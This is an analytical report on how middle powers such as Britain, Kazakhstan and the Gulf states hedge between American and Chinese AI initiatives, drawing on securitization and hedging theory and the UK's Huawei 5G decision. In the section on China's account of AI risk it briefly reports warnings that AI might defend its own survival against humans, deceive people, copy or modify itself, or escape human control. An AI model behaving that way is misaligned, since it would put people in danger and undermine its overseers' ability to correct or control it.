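# How Middle Powers Hedge Between the United States and China on AI Safety and Security

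## Middle powers and what the United States and China ask of them

In late June 2026 Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, in Washington. Three weeks later Kazakhstan became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China set up in Shanghai. As of late October no other state belonged to both, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

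American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest AI models, and their governments compete over AI chips and rules. Each government also asks other states to accept its account of AI's dangers and to sign commitments based on it. The more capable of these states are called middle powers. Many are military allies of the United States, which makes choosing between the two governments harder for them than for Kazakhstan, because they rely on Washington for defence as well as chips.

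### Who counts as a middle power

The idea of a middle power dates back at least to the sixteenth century, when the Italian writer Giovanni Botero placed a class of states between the great and the small (Patrick, 2026, *The Middle Power Moment*). The modern term comes from Canadian officials, who used it in the negotiations that founded the United Nations to argue that countries like Canada and Australia deserved a larger say than small states. In *Is anyone a middle power?*, Robertson and Carr (2023) trace four definitions that scholars have used since. The functional definition is based on what a state contributes to international bodies, and the hierarchical definition on its economic or military rank. The behavioural definition covers states that work through multilateral institutions and act as good citizens of the international order. The identity definition includes any state that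 calls itself a middle power.

Robertson and Carr think none of these definitions still works. Canada and Australia usually rank between eighth and fifteenth in economic or military size, which is not the middle of 195 states, and scholars have mostly left out Russia, Brazil and Iran, which rank close to them. Robertson and Carr also followed six self-described middle powers (Canada, Australia, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico) over two decades. They found that the theory no longer distinguished these states from others, and concluded that scholars should retire the concept. Richard Higgott, who helped propose the behavioural definition in 1993, has moved partway toward their view. Higgott (2026) calls the "good international citizen" model outdated and describes today's middle powers as pragmatic states that hedge between the major powers issue by issue.

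Writers on AI policy use the term without most of these associations. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) applies it to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops and who governs it. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* uses it for most advanced economies other than those two. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest definition. It requires that a country host no frontier developer, meaning that no company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from a Californian law. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral and Cohere train their own general-purpose models, but both companies fall below the threshold. The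 paper deliberately leaves out wealth as a criterion, so Kenya and Nigeria qualify.

The two literatures disagree most about four cases:

- **The European Union** is not a state, so a ranking of states has no place for it, and Patrick puts it in a note under a table of G20 members. In AI policy it is hard to leave out, because it writes the law on AI models for a whole continent.
- **India** sees itself as a future great power. Some scholars would rather call it an "awkward power", a label they also give Saudi Arabia and Brazil. Leicht and Chatham House both count India as an AI middle power without much fuss.
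- **The Gulf states** rarely qualify in the older literature, even though Saudi Arabia ranks ninth in the world in military spending. Writers on AI include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which have the money and the energy to host data centres.
- **Taiwan** is the hardest case. It makes nearly all the leading AI chips, yet few governments recognise it as a state. It does not appear among the sixteen countries that Chatham House lists as middle powers alongside the EU. (Little follows from that, since the list is a selection of case studies and omits Australia too.)

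To compare which governments sign which agreements, a middle power can be defined as a state, or the EU, that has significant technological or diplomatic influence but does not develop frontier AI on the scale of the United States or China. India and the Gulf states clearly qualify. Taiwan has the technological influence, but its limited diplomatic recognition excludes it from most forums where governments sign agreements.

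### Who holds which part of the supply chain

A modern AI model depends on a long supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements, but a few links are enough to follow the politics. One set of companies designs the chips, and another fabricates them using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Data centres house thousands of the finished processors, which work alongside fast memory chips. Developers use these data centres to train and run frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

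American companies dominate chip design. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Manufacturing the chips, however, depends on companies outside the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones (The Republic of Agora, 2025). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that South Korea leads in the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need and that Japan contributes materials and precision engineering. China accounts for some 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026).

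So several American allies make things that the American AI industry cannot easily replace, but they are much weaker in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined. The gap in spending suggests that this share will not rise quickly. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), projects that America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026 alone. The EU hopes for about €30 billion in total for its AI "gigafactories", two thirds of it from private investors who have yet to commit.

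China is much closer to the United States in notable AI models than in compute. According to South Korean ministry figures reported by Brookings, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. These counts weight a middling model the same as a world-leading one, so they overstate the position of countries below the top, and Brookings notes that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. South Korea is the leading maker of such memory, which gives it considerable influence over how far China catches up.

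Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Users of a closed model depend on the developer's servers, and a government can order the developer to cut off access, as Washington did for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Nobody can recall weights that a user has already downloaded. Chinese companies offer open-weight models close to the frontier at very low cost, and these do not need Chinese hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips are helping Chinese models to spread. A country can therefore depend on the United States for chips and on China for models.

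It also matters whether a country owns a link or only hosts it. Liu and Turobov connect Swiss-headquartered companies to nine positions in the chain but find only one on Swiss soil, while Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory. Neither owning nor hosting a link by itself gives a government control. The UAE will host a one-gigawatt cluster for the American developer OpenAI. Japan's Noetra project plans to train Japanese robotics models on a domestic cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, but those chips remain exposed to American jurisdiction. American law also weakens the Dutch hold on lithography, because American export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology.

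Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialise until they become indispensable in one segment of the supply chain. But Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their positions as leverage, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. Both could be right, since a supplier may get a better hearing than a customer even if it never makes threats.

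### Safety and security, allies and partners

Governments use the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" loosely, but they refer to two different kinds of promise. A safety commitment is a promise to limit harm from AI systems themselves. The clearest example is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. No other jurisdiction among the twenty that Schwab and colleagues mapped imposes a binding duty of this kind on model developers, and only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law. A security commitment is a promise to deny an adversary technology or advantage. The Netherlands makes one by keeping ASML's most advanced machines out of China.

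Some measures serve both safety and security. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon guards against both a defect in the model and an enemy who might exploit it. But safety rules and security promises burden different parties. A safety rule mostly burdens the developer, which for a middle power is usually a foreign company that it "cannot license or tax", in the words of Schwab and colleagues. A security promise burdens the country's own exporters and risks retaliation from China. That difference alone is a reason to expect governments to sign safety declarations more readily than export rules, whatever they believe about the danger.

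Middle powers also differ in whether they are treaty allies or partners of the United States. Treaty allies have a formal defence pact with Washington, and they include Japan, South Korea, Australia and the other NATO members. Partners, such as India, Singapore and the UAE, cooperate closely with Washington without such a pact. The EU doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it has no defence treaty with the United States but most of its members belong to NATO.

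A partner that refuses an American request puts chips, investment and access to models at risk. An ally also has to think about its defence. Patrick judges that no European ally wants to endanger its security ties with the United States, and neither do Australia, Canada, Japan or South Korea, even as these governments come to see Washington as "a problem to be managed" and look for other friends. But allies do not always stand closer to Washington on AI than partners do. Chatham House describes the UAE, which is not a treaty ally, as having picked a side, while France, which is one, at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica.

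### What Washington and Beijing want

The United States wants other states to help keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, to build on American technology, and increasingly to stay out of Chinese initiatives. The reasoning is that AI is a race. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and American officials accuse China of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report, carries a State Department statement that members of Pax Silica cannot be trusted partners while taking a substantive part in initiatives that advance "a competing vision for super intelligence". A draft letter from the department, which Reuters obtained in August, goes further and rules out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish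 whether the department would send it. Brookings considers it significant that the draft never names China, since the wording could also cover projects that middle powers set up among themselves. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, argued in a July post discussed in GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* that middle powers have no coherent basis for aligning with one another.

Beijing asks for less, at least on paper. It invites states to join WAICO, to help write AI standards there and, by joining, to lend weight to its charge that the United States wants a monopoly on AI. "AI should not be owned by major countries," the Chinese embassy in Washington said. WAICO's 29 founders include Russia and Pakistan, and China has tolerated Kazakhstan's membership in both camps. Kyle Chan of Brookings attributes the softer tone to Beijing's need to court other countries to build a network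 of allies, which Washington already has. The openness may also be meant to make other countries dependent on China. Wang reports in *EU tech sovereignty may be illusion* that a Chinese academic advised Beijing to use Trump's second term to make its products indispensable to middle powers. That is one scholar's view, not government policy, but a state that adopted China's cheap models and joined WAICO could become dependent without signing a promise to China.

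Kazakhstan could accept both invitations partly because it had no American defence guarantee to lose. American allies do have one, and Washington is asking them for more demanding commitments. They may adopt both the American account of the danger and the demanding measures that come with it, repeat the language but weaken the measures, or resist. In each case, they may be acting because they agree about the threat, fear losing American protection, or want to be able to change course later.

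## What a threat framing is, and what counts as adopting, diluting or resisting one

A threat framing is a public account of who or what is dangerous, to whom, and which measures the danger justifies. Securitization theory explains how such accounts gain acceptance. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in full in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They were less interested in whether a threat is real than in how people come to treat something as a threat.

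### From a speech to exceptional measures

Wæver built on the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people use some sentences to perform an act rather than describe one. A couple who say "I do" at their wedding, for example, are getting married by saying it. In the same way, Wæver argued, a leader who calls an issue a matter of security claims a special right to deal with it by unusual means.

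Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* describes the sequence that the 1998 book built on this idea. A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the state or its economy. The book calls the declaration a securitizing move and the valued thing the referent object. The audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the speaker can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as overriding a rule. Many moves fail, but a speaker's chances improve with authority over the audience, an argument in the familiar form of a security warning, and a threat that looks plausible.

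The book is less clear about what counts as success. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, points out that the book lists emergency action as a component of securitization, yet also says that nobody need adopt an emergency measure so long as someone argues that the threat exists. A few pages later, the book makes success depend on the audience alone. Under Floyd's own definition, which leaves out the audience, securitization succeeds when someone identifies a threat, then changes their behaviour or orders others to change theirs, and justifies the change by that same threat, even if the action is quite ordinary.

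Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, keeps the audience as part of securitization theory but doubts that the theory describes it properly. A shared understanding of a threat implies that the audience accepts it voluntarily, which leaves out coercion and silence. Stritzel asks what happens when the speaker is a dictator. It is also hard to tell when an audience has been persuaded, or which audience matters when there are several.

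This objection applies with some force to alliances. An allied government depends on Washington for its defence, so it may go along with an American threat framing because it agrees or because it fears the consequences of refusing, and its public statement could read the same either way. It also has to persuade a domestic audience. Floyd distinguishes a securitizing move, made by someone who can act on the threat or order others to act, from a securitizing request, made by someone who wants another party to act. Most American appeals to allies are requests in this sense. If the Netherlands stops a shipment of machines to China, the Dutch government has done the securitizing, before its own parliament and exporters.

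### Three dangers under the same words

Official talk about AI regularly runs together three dangers that call for different measures:

- **A rival state gains the lead.** The danger is to the power and safety of the United States and its allies, and the enemy is usually China. The remedy is to deny the rival chips, exclude its suppliers and build faster.
- **AI systems cause a catastrophe or escape human control.** This would threaten everyone, the rival included. The remedy is testing, limits on what developers may do, and rules that work best if the rival follows them too.
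- **A country depends on a foreign supplier** that can cut it off or attach conditions. Here the buyer's freedom to act is at stake, and the remedy is domestic capacity or several competing suppliers.

A government that worries mostly about the race has a reason not to slow its developers down, one that worries mostly about loss of control has a reason to negotiate with Beijing, and one that worries about dependence has to be careful with friendly suppliers as well as hostile ones. Before the cut-off of June 2026, Leicht warned middle powers in *The Awareness Gap* that if much of the world came to run on models reached through American servers, the United States could gain enormous control by attaching conditions to continued access.

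Washington and Beijing both use the fear of dependence against each other, though it does not need much encouragement. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the organisation AI Safety Connect, told a Chinese news site in October 2026 that many countries worry AI will bring new forms of technological dependence, according to the interview published by 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*

Shared vocabulary makes it hard to see whether a government has adopted, diluted or resisted a threat framing. Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) measures which terms appear near each other more often than chance would predict in official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. In the EU texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health", which fits a law that treats AI as a product to certify. In the American texts, it was most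 closely associated with "robustness", an engineering term. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability".

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different objects under the same name. That may be too strong, since governments with different emphases can still agree on a particular test or limit. None of the highest-scoring terms in their American results refers to China or to a race, although both were central to American policy in those years. The texts they name for the United States include President Biden's 2023 executive order, so their method probably picked up the language of domestic regulation and missed the language Washington uses with its allies.

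### How the American account moved

In October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and days later the United States attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The public theme was harm from AI systems themselves. But according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Biden's AI policy was still founded on countering China through export controls and other measures. In its last days, in January 2025, the administration issued a "diffusion framework" that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. It put India in the middle tier and split the EU's members between tiers. Leicht found it puzzling that this caused so little public reaction in the affected countries.

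The rival's lead was already part of the American account before President Trump returned to office. His administration rescinded the diffusion framework and dropped most of the talk of safety. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, whose declaration the United States and Britain refused to sign, Vice President JD Vance warned European allies against "partnering with such regimes". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which records the warning, argues that the security framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into questions of national survival. It also quotes a statement from a congressional hearing that the way to beat China is to outrace it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In the terms of securitization theory, the threat to survival takes regulation, an ordinary policy subject, out of ordinary debate.

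In June 2025 the Commerce Department dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The AI Action Plan followed in July under the title *Winning the Race*. It opens with Trump's statement that achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a "national security imperative". The plan has only three substantive references to China, by the Australian Institute's count, but the race in its title is implicitly against China. Shortly before the plan appeared, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip it had previously restricted. Allies whom Washington was asking to give up Chinese customers therefore had reason to question how existential the threat was.

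In late 2026, a US president again spoke of harm from AI systems. On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

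This was not a return to 2023. Only two months earlier, Trump had still been describing AI as a race, and the State Department had warned Pax Silica members against rival initiatives. Washington was now discussing shared safeguards with the government whose AI organisation it wanted its partners to avoid. A middle power that wanted to adopt the American account in December 2026 would therefore have had to choose which part.

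### The Chinese account

China's 2017 AI plan presented AI as a pillar of national strength, and its later rules on algorithms and generated content are meant to balance economic growth with social stability. Abroad, Beijing talks mostly about cooperation. It launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. In July 2025, a few days after the American plan, it released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, in which it promises to help developing countries build AI capacity and calls for global governance through the United Nations. The Australian Institute's article describes this as a mixture of real conviction and diplomatic strategy, which seems fair, though the proportions are unclear.

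Concern in China about losing control of AI dates back to at least 2020. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) records a warning that year by Fang Binxing, a prominent cybersecurity expert, that AI which came to defend its own "right to survive" could fight against human beings. It also quotes a 2024 document from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, which urged caution about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The paper describes the scholars who worried about human extinction as an influential minority.

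By autumn 2026 the concern had appeared in more official sources. In September China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which names both loss of control and malicious use, as Miailhe noted in the interview with 张. That month the state-run Global Times reported that three researchers at the American developer Anthropic had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig, *2026*, 2026). The warnings drew attention in China partly because policymakers there "have been preparing for some of the same risks", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

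Then, on 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning that in what it called an intelligence explosion, AI might come to pursue aims that people neither expected nor wanted, and humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says no Chinese outlet of such standing had used stronger words about the danger. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs says some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Still, Chinese officials who want to argue internally for limits now have a respectable text to cite.

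Beijing asks so little of other governments that they can repeat its account while giving up almost nothing, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they believe. Agreeing with Washington about chips is stronger evidence because it can mean losing sales.

### A rule for coding responses

To compare governments, it helps to look for evidence of three kinds, each harder to fake than the one before it:

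1. **Words.** In an official speech or document, the government names the same source of danger, and the same thing at risk, as the leading state does.
2. **Institutions.** It passes a law, gives an agency a mandate or joins a coalition for that stated purpose.
3. **Costs borne.** It accepts a loss that it could have avoided, such as forgone exports, a slower and dearer network, or Chinese retaliation.

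A government *adopts* a framing when it accepts the main burdens the framing entails. It *dilutes* the framing when it uses the same words or sets up the institutions, but refuses or reduces those burdens. It *resists* when it publicly rejects the framing or acts against it, for example by joining a body that Washington has asked it to avoid. A government that says and does nothing gets no code, because it may never have been asked.

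When the levels disagree, this report classifies a government by the costs it has accepted. A government that stops sales to China but never mentions China in public therefore counts as adopting, with a note that the words are missing. This is a judgement call, and someone who cared mainly about public opinion might reasonably make the opposite one.

The rule can mislead readers who confuse the danger from AI systems with the danger from China, or who ignore the date. A government that sets up an institute to test models for dangerous capabilities is responding to the danger from AI systems, which is not evidence that it accepts the American account of China. A government that signed a safety declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023 was in line with Washington. If it signed a similar one in Paris in 2025, it was departing from Washington, even though its own position had not changed.

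The rule also doesn't reveal motives. Mark Salter had proposed treating new policies as proof of securitization, but Floyd objects that a government might have launched a policy regardless of the threat. Floyd instead looks for the justification that officials give. That helps, but Floyd accepts that officials can be insincere, and an official who wants to please an ally or avoid offending China has good reason to choose the justification carefully. This problem is central to the next case.

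### Huawei and Britain's 5G networks

While Britain was building its 5G networks, the United States pressed its allies to exclude Huawei, the world's leading maker of the equipment. It argued that Huawei might hand sensitive information to Beijing, which combined the fear of a rival state with the fear of a foreign supplier.

Britain at first accepted much of the argument but not its conclusion. On 28 January 2020 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on "high risk vendors", including Huawei. The advice told operators to keep such vendors out of the sensitive core of the network and to limit them to 35 percent of the rest. Technology's Legal Edge (2020), a legal blog, explained that enforcement was not yet strong, although the government expected operators to follow the advice and had promised legislation. The NCSC classified Huawei as high risk partly because of its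 large share of the British market and partly because Chinese law could oblige it to act for the state.

This counts as dilution under the coding rule because Britain had adopted the threat language and begun to build an institution, but asked operators to bear only part of the cost. Business Insider's *The UK says it will remove Huawei from its 5G network* describes the government as having ignored the Trump administration's warnings. That is a little unfair to the January decision, since Britain had heard the warning and decided that it could manage the risk.

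In May 2020 the United States changed its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to some goods made abroad. According to 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report*, the change meant that no company anywhere could be part of Huawei's supply chain if it used American technology in its design tools or manufacturing. Nearly all advanced chipmaking uses some, so Huawei was about to lose the chips its equipment relied on.

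On 14 July the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The Canary reported Dowden as saying that the decision would delay 5G by two to three years and could add £2 billion to its cost. By accepting the delay and expense of the ban Washington had asked for, Britain had moved from diluting the threat framing to adopting it in under six months.

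### Persuasion or constraint

The official explanation points to constraint. The government said it had acted "in response to new US sanctions", in a statement quoted in WorldECR's *UK to phase out Huawei from 5G telecoms 'by 2027'* (2020). A note at the top of the revised advice from NCSC (2020) gives the same reason. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* agrees, arguing that Britain's way of managing risk stayed the same while Huawei's circumstances changed. On this reading, the government didn't have to change its mind about China, because Huawei's product had become worse.

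The NCSC estimated that the sanctions would affect Huawei's supply within three to twelve months, but Huawei had offered to set aside enough stock to cover two British operators for five years. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* quotes these details, along with the agency's remark that supply problems did not directly affect its strategy for limiting the risk. The larger worry was that Huawei would have to rebuild its products around unfamiliar parts, and that British inspectors could not vouch for the result. American rules still created this constraint, but the government had some choice about how to respond.

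The government was also under pressure to exclude Huawei. Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, wrote that it had "finally given in" to the United States and to many of its own Conservative members of Parliament. DW's *UK bans Huawei from 5G networks* (2020) placed the reversal in the context of growing tension between Britain and China. Ministers who already had doubts about Huawei would have found the sanctions convenient because they provided a technical reason for the ban, which offends Beijing less than an accusation does.

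Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Timing.** Persuasion predicts a change after new information or argument about the threat, and constraint predicts one after a change in what the government can do. The decision came two months after the new American rule, which favours constraint, though relations with China were getting worse over the same months.
- **Scope.** A government acting only on the sanctions would exclude the equipment that they affected. Britain also ordered out equipment that was already installed and that Huawei had built before the rule took effect. This suggests something beyond constraint, unless the worry was about spare parts and updates for the old equipment.
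- **Other countries.** The sanctions damaged Huawei's products for every customer. Germany faced the same problem and did not agree with its operators to take Huawei out of its core networks until 2024. The sanctions therefore did not force a ban by themselves.
- **Persistence.** If Washington lifted the sanctions and Britain kept the ban, that would be good evidence of persuasion, or at least of a new conviction at home. It has not happened, so this test remains unused.
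- **Private records.** Minutes of the National Security Council meeting that took the decision would show whether ministers had wanted a full ban before May, and what they thought refusing would cost them in Washington.

The public evidence suggests that the sanctions explain why Britain changed its policy in July 2020, and that domestic opinion helps explain why it went as far as it did. American argument alone had produced the January compromise. Under the coding rule, the case counts as "adopt" whether or not ministers believed Washington's claims, and only evidence like this can show whether they did.

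## What hedging is and when it pays

In January 2020 Britain capped Huawei's share of its 5G networks, which gave neither Washington nor Beijing what it wanted and left ministers some room to change course. Many scholars of international relations would call this hedging, but it might also have been a compromise between departments or a way to put off a decision. Governments caught between the United States and China on AI often look just as ambiguous from outside, so the term is useful only if its definition excludes some of these cases.

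The term "hedging" comes from finance. A farmer who sells part of the harvest in advance at a fixed price gives up some profit if prices rise but loses less if they fall. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, argues that governments hedge much as farmers, fund managers and commodity traders do when the stakes are high and the future is unclear. Cheng-Chwee Kuik teaches at the National University of Malaysia and led the team that wrote Malaysia's first defence white paper. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, disagree with much of Kuik's earlier account of hedging but credit it with a decisive influence on the field.

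### Between balancing and bandwagoning

Alliance theorists used to describe two main ways for a weaker state to respond to a rising power. Kuik (2024), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, describes them as rejecting the power and accepting it. A state can reject the power by balancing, which means building up its own forces and allying with one of the power's rivals, or accept it by bandwagoning, which means siding with it to share its gains or escape its pressure.

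Kuik defines hedging, in the Asan Forum's *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia*, as "insurance-seeking behavior under high-stakes and high-uncertainty conditions". The definition has three parts. The state refuses to take sides and avoids rigid alignments. It takes opposite measures at the same time, so that one offsets the risk in another. It also spreads its ties among several partners to have a fallback. Kuik (2022), in a reply to critics, expanded the list to four, with impartiality as a separate item.

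Hedging is more active than neutrality, which a state can achieve by declaring itself impartial and staying uninvolved. Kuik cites Vietnam as a "heavy hedger". In April 2020 it accused the Chinese coast guard of deliberately sinking a fishing boat, a month after an American aircraft carrier visited a Vietnamese port. Yet it kept up regular exchanges between the two countries' communist parties and did not join Western criticism of China's handling of the pandemic. It had also ruled out military alliances and foreign bases in its 2019 defence white paper. Malaysia is a "light hedger" because it shows China more deference and defies it less directly.

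Kuik also listed signs that a state had stopped hedging and begun to balance against China, including joining American-led groupings, helping with technological decoupling and developing separate supply chains. By these signs Australia was balancing in 2020 and Japan and India were close to it, while South Korea and the Southeast Asian states were not. Two of the signs closely resemble what Washington now asks of its allies on AI. By Kuik's list, a government that stops selling chipmaking machines to China has therefore moved some way towards balancing, even if its diplomats still say they don't want to choose sides.

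### Kuik's matrix

*Theorizing Hedging* examines when states start and stop hedging, and why they hedge in different ways. According to UKM's *New Publication* (2026), a state's international position largely determines whether it hedges, and domestic politics shapes how it does so. Kuik describes the international position with a two-by-two matrix, based on how certain a state is about its main threat and about its main ally's support.

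The entries below are inferences about what each combination of the two dimensions should produce, not Kuik's wording.

| | Ally's support looks certain | Ally's support looks uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Main threat looks certain** | Balance alongside the ally | Arm alone, give way, or look for other protectors |
| **Main threat looks uncertain** | Lean on the ally but avoid provoking its rival | Hedge |

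The top right cell is the hardest to predict, because a state that knows who threatens it but doubts that help will come has no good option. The useful prediction is that an ally that begins to doubt Washington, and so moves from left to right, will become less willing to commit itself, even if China has done nothing new. A theory based only on the Chinese threat would not predict this.

Responses to Covid-19 show how hedges can vary in form. In late January 2020 Singapore barred foreign nationals who had recently been in China. Cambodia refused to restrict travel, and its leader, Hun Sen, flew to Beijing to meet President Xi. Malaysia at first resisted a petition for restrictions with more than 400,000 signatures, then introduced them province by province, following China's lockdowns. All three faced the same virus and the same two great powers, and Kuik explains such differences partly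 by what each government needs to keep its legitimacy at home.

Scholars disagree about whether growing rivalry leaves less room to hedge. Kuik wrote in 2020 that only open war would eliminate that room, and that great powers who press small states to choose make a new cold war more likely. Korolev, in *When Hedging Fails* (2025), thinks the stakes rise well before war, because a hedger faces more pressure from both sides as they balance against each other. Chang, in *Not between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, disagrees that the room shrinks and argues that rivalry gives states more reason to protect their autonomy. On AI, Korolev's view seems more accurate, at least for Washington's partners. A rule like the one in the State Department's draft letter, which would bar members of Pax Silica from competing initiatives, can reduce their room to hedge even in peacetime.

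### The objection that everyone hedges

Chang's main complaint is that the usual concept of hedging is unfalsifiable. Studies have found Australia, Japan, South Korea, India and most of Southeast Asia to be hedging at one time or another, and Chang remarks that North Korea seems to be the only state in the region left out. One typology lists six kinds of hedging, each a different combination of economic, military and diplomatic alignment. Together they cover almost everything except complete alignment and complete opposition, which are rare in peacetime.

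In *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia*, Haacke compared scholars' conclusions about the same countries. One pair of scholars identified Southeast Asia's hedgers as Singapore, Indonesia, Myanmar and Brunei, while another pair listed Malaysia, Singapore, Laos and Thailand. Singapore was the only state that scholars consistently counted as a hedger. Haacke then applied a stricter test to Singapore and concluded that it was balancing against China.

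Critics have proposed several revisions to the concept of hedging. Lim and Cooper's *Reassessing hedging* excludes trade and diplomatic talks with China, because almost every state engages in both and neither involves a sacrifice of security. It defines hedging as sending ambiguous signals about how far a state shares a great power's security interests. A state that does this gives up some of the protection that a clear commitment would bring.

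Haacke proposes to clarify the concept of hedging by separating risks from threats. A threat comes from an actor who seems to have both the intention and the ability to do harm now. A risk is a possible harm, which a government weighs by its likelihood and size. States respond to threats by balancing or bandwagoning, and they hedge against risks. On this view, scholars who define hedging as a mixture of mild balancing and mild bandwagoning confuse responses to risks with responses to threats.

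The distinction fits well with securitization theory. A government that has accepted the American account of China as a present danger should be balancing, and one that is still hedging has presumably not accepted all of it. Haacke and Ciorciari mention the recent securitization of China in some countries as an example of a state being reclassified from a risk to a threat.

Haacke looks for three signs: whether leaders talk about a present danger or a possible one, whether the armed forces prepare for a particular enemy, and whether the state leaves it unclear whom it would side with if things went badly. On the first, Malaysian officials made it their policy not to view China as a threat, whereas Singapore's prime minister said in 2016 that small countries like Singapore had "no chance of survival" if rules did not matter. On the third, Malaysia exercised with both the American and Chinese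 navies, while Singapore hosted American surveillance aircraft and had only modest military ties with China.

The first sign is the weakest. Kuik calls hedging "a policy without pronouncement", since a government would annoy both sides by announcing it. Haacke concedes that smaller states often avoid naming a great power as a threat even when they see one. A government that is quietly balancing may therefore sound the same as one that is hedging, so what they buy and whom they train with are better evidence.

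Much of the literature treats a state as hedging if it grows rich by trading with China and relies on the United States for defence. Chang objects that these are policies in different sectors, and that neither reduces the risk in the other. Chang argues that a state has to be ambiguous within a sector to count as hedging there.

Other critics doubt that the supposed hedgers have a strategy. Jones and Jenne (2021), in *Hedging and grand strategy in Southeast Asian foreign policy*, call the concept a vague residual category and think scholars exaggerate how deliberately these states act. John Hemmings, who studied American, Japanese and Australian responses to China, suggested that apparent hedging may only reflect departments that could not agree on a strategy. Haacke and Ciorciari answer that governments normally make strategy by bargaining between departments, so a compromise can still be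 deliberate. That's fair, but anyone who claims to have found a hedge then has to show that somebody chose it.

### A test for hedging

Taken together, these repairs suggest four questions to ask about a policy that seems to face both ways.

1. **Cost.** Has the government given up something it could have kept? Exporting to China pays for itself, so it is ordinary trade and tells us little.
2. **Same risk.** Do the opposite measures deal with the same danger? Selling cars to one power and buying missiles from the other do not.
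3. **Fallback.** Would the arrangement still work if the main partner withdrew? A state that refuses some of its ally's requests but has nowhere else to turn has limited its alignment, not hedged.
4. **Decision.** Did someone with authority over both measures approve the combination, and keep it after the contradiction became obvious? If two ministries are working against each other, or the cabinet keeps postponing the question, this is indecision.

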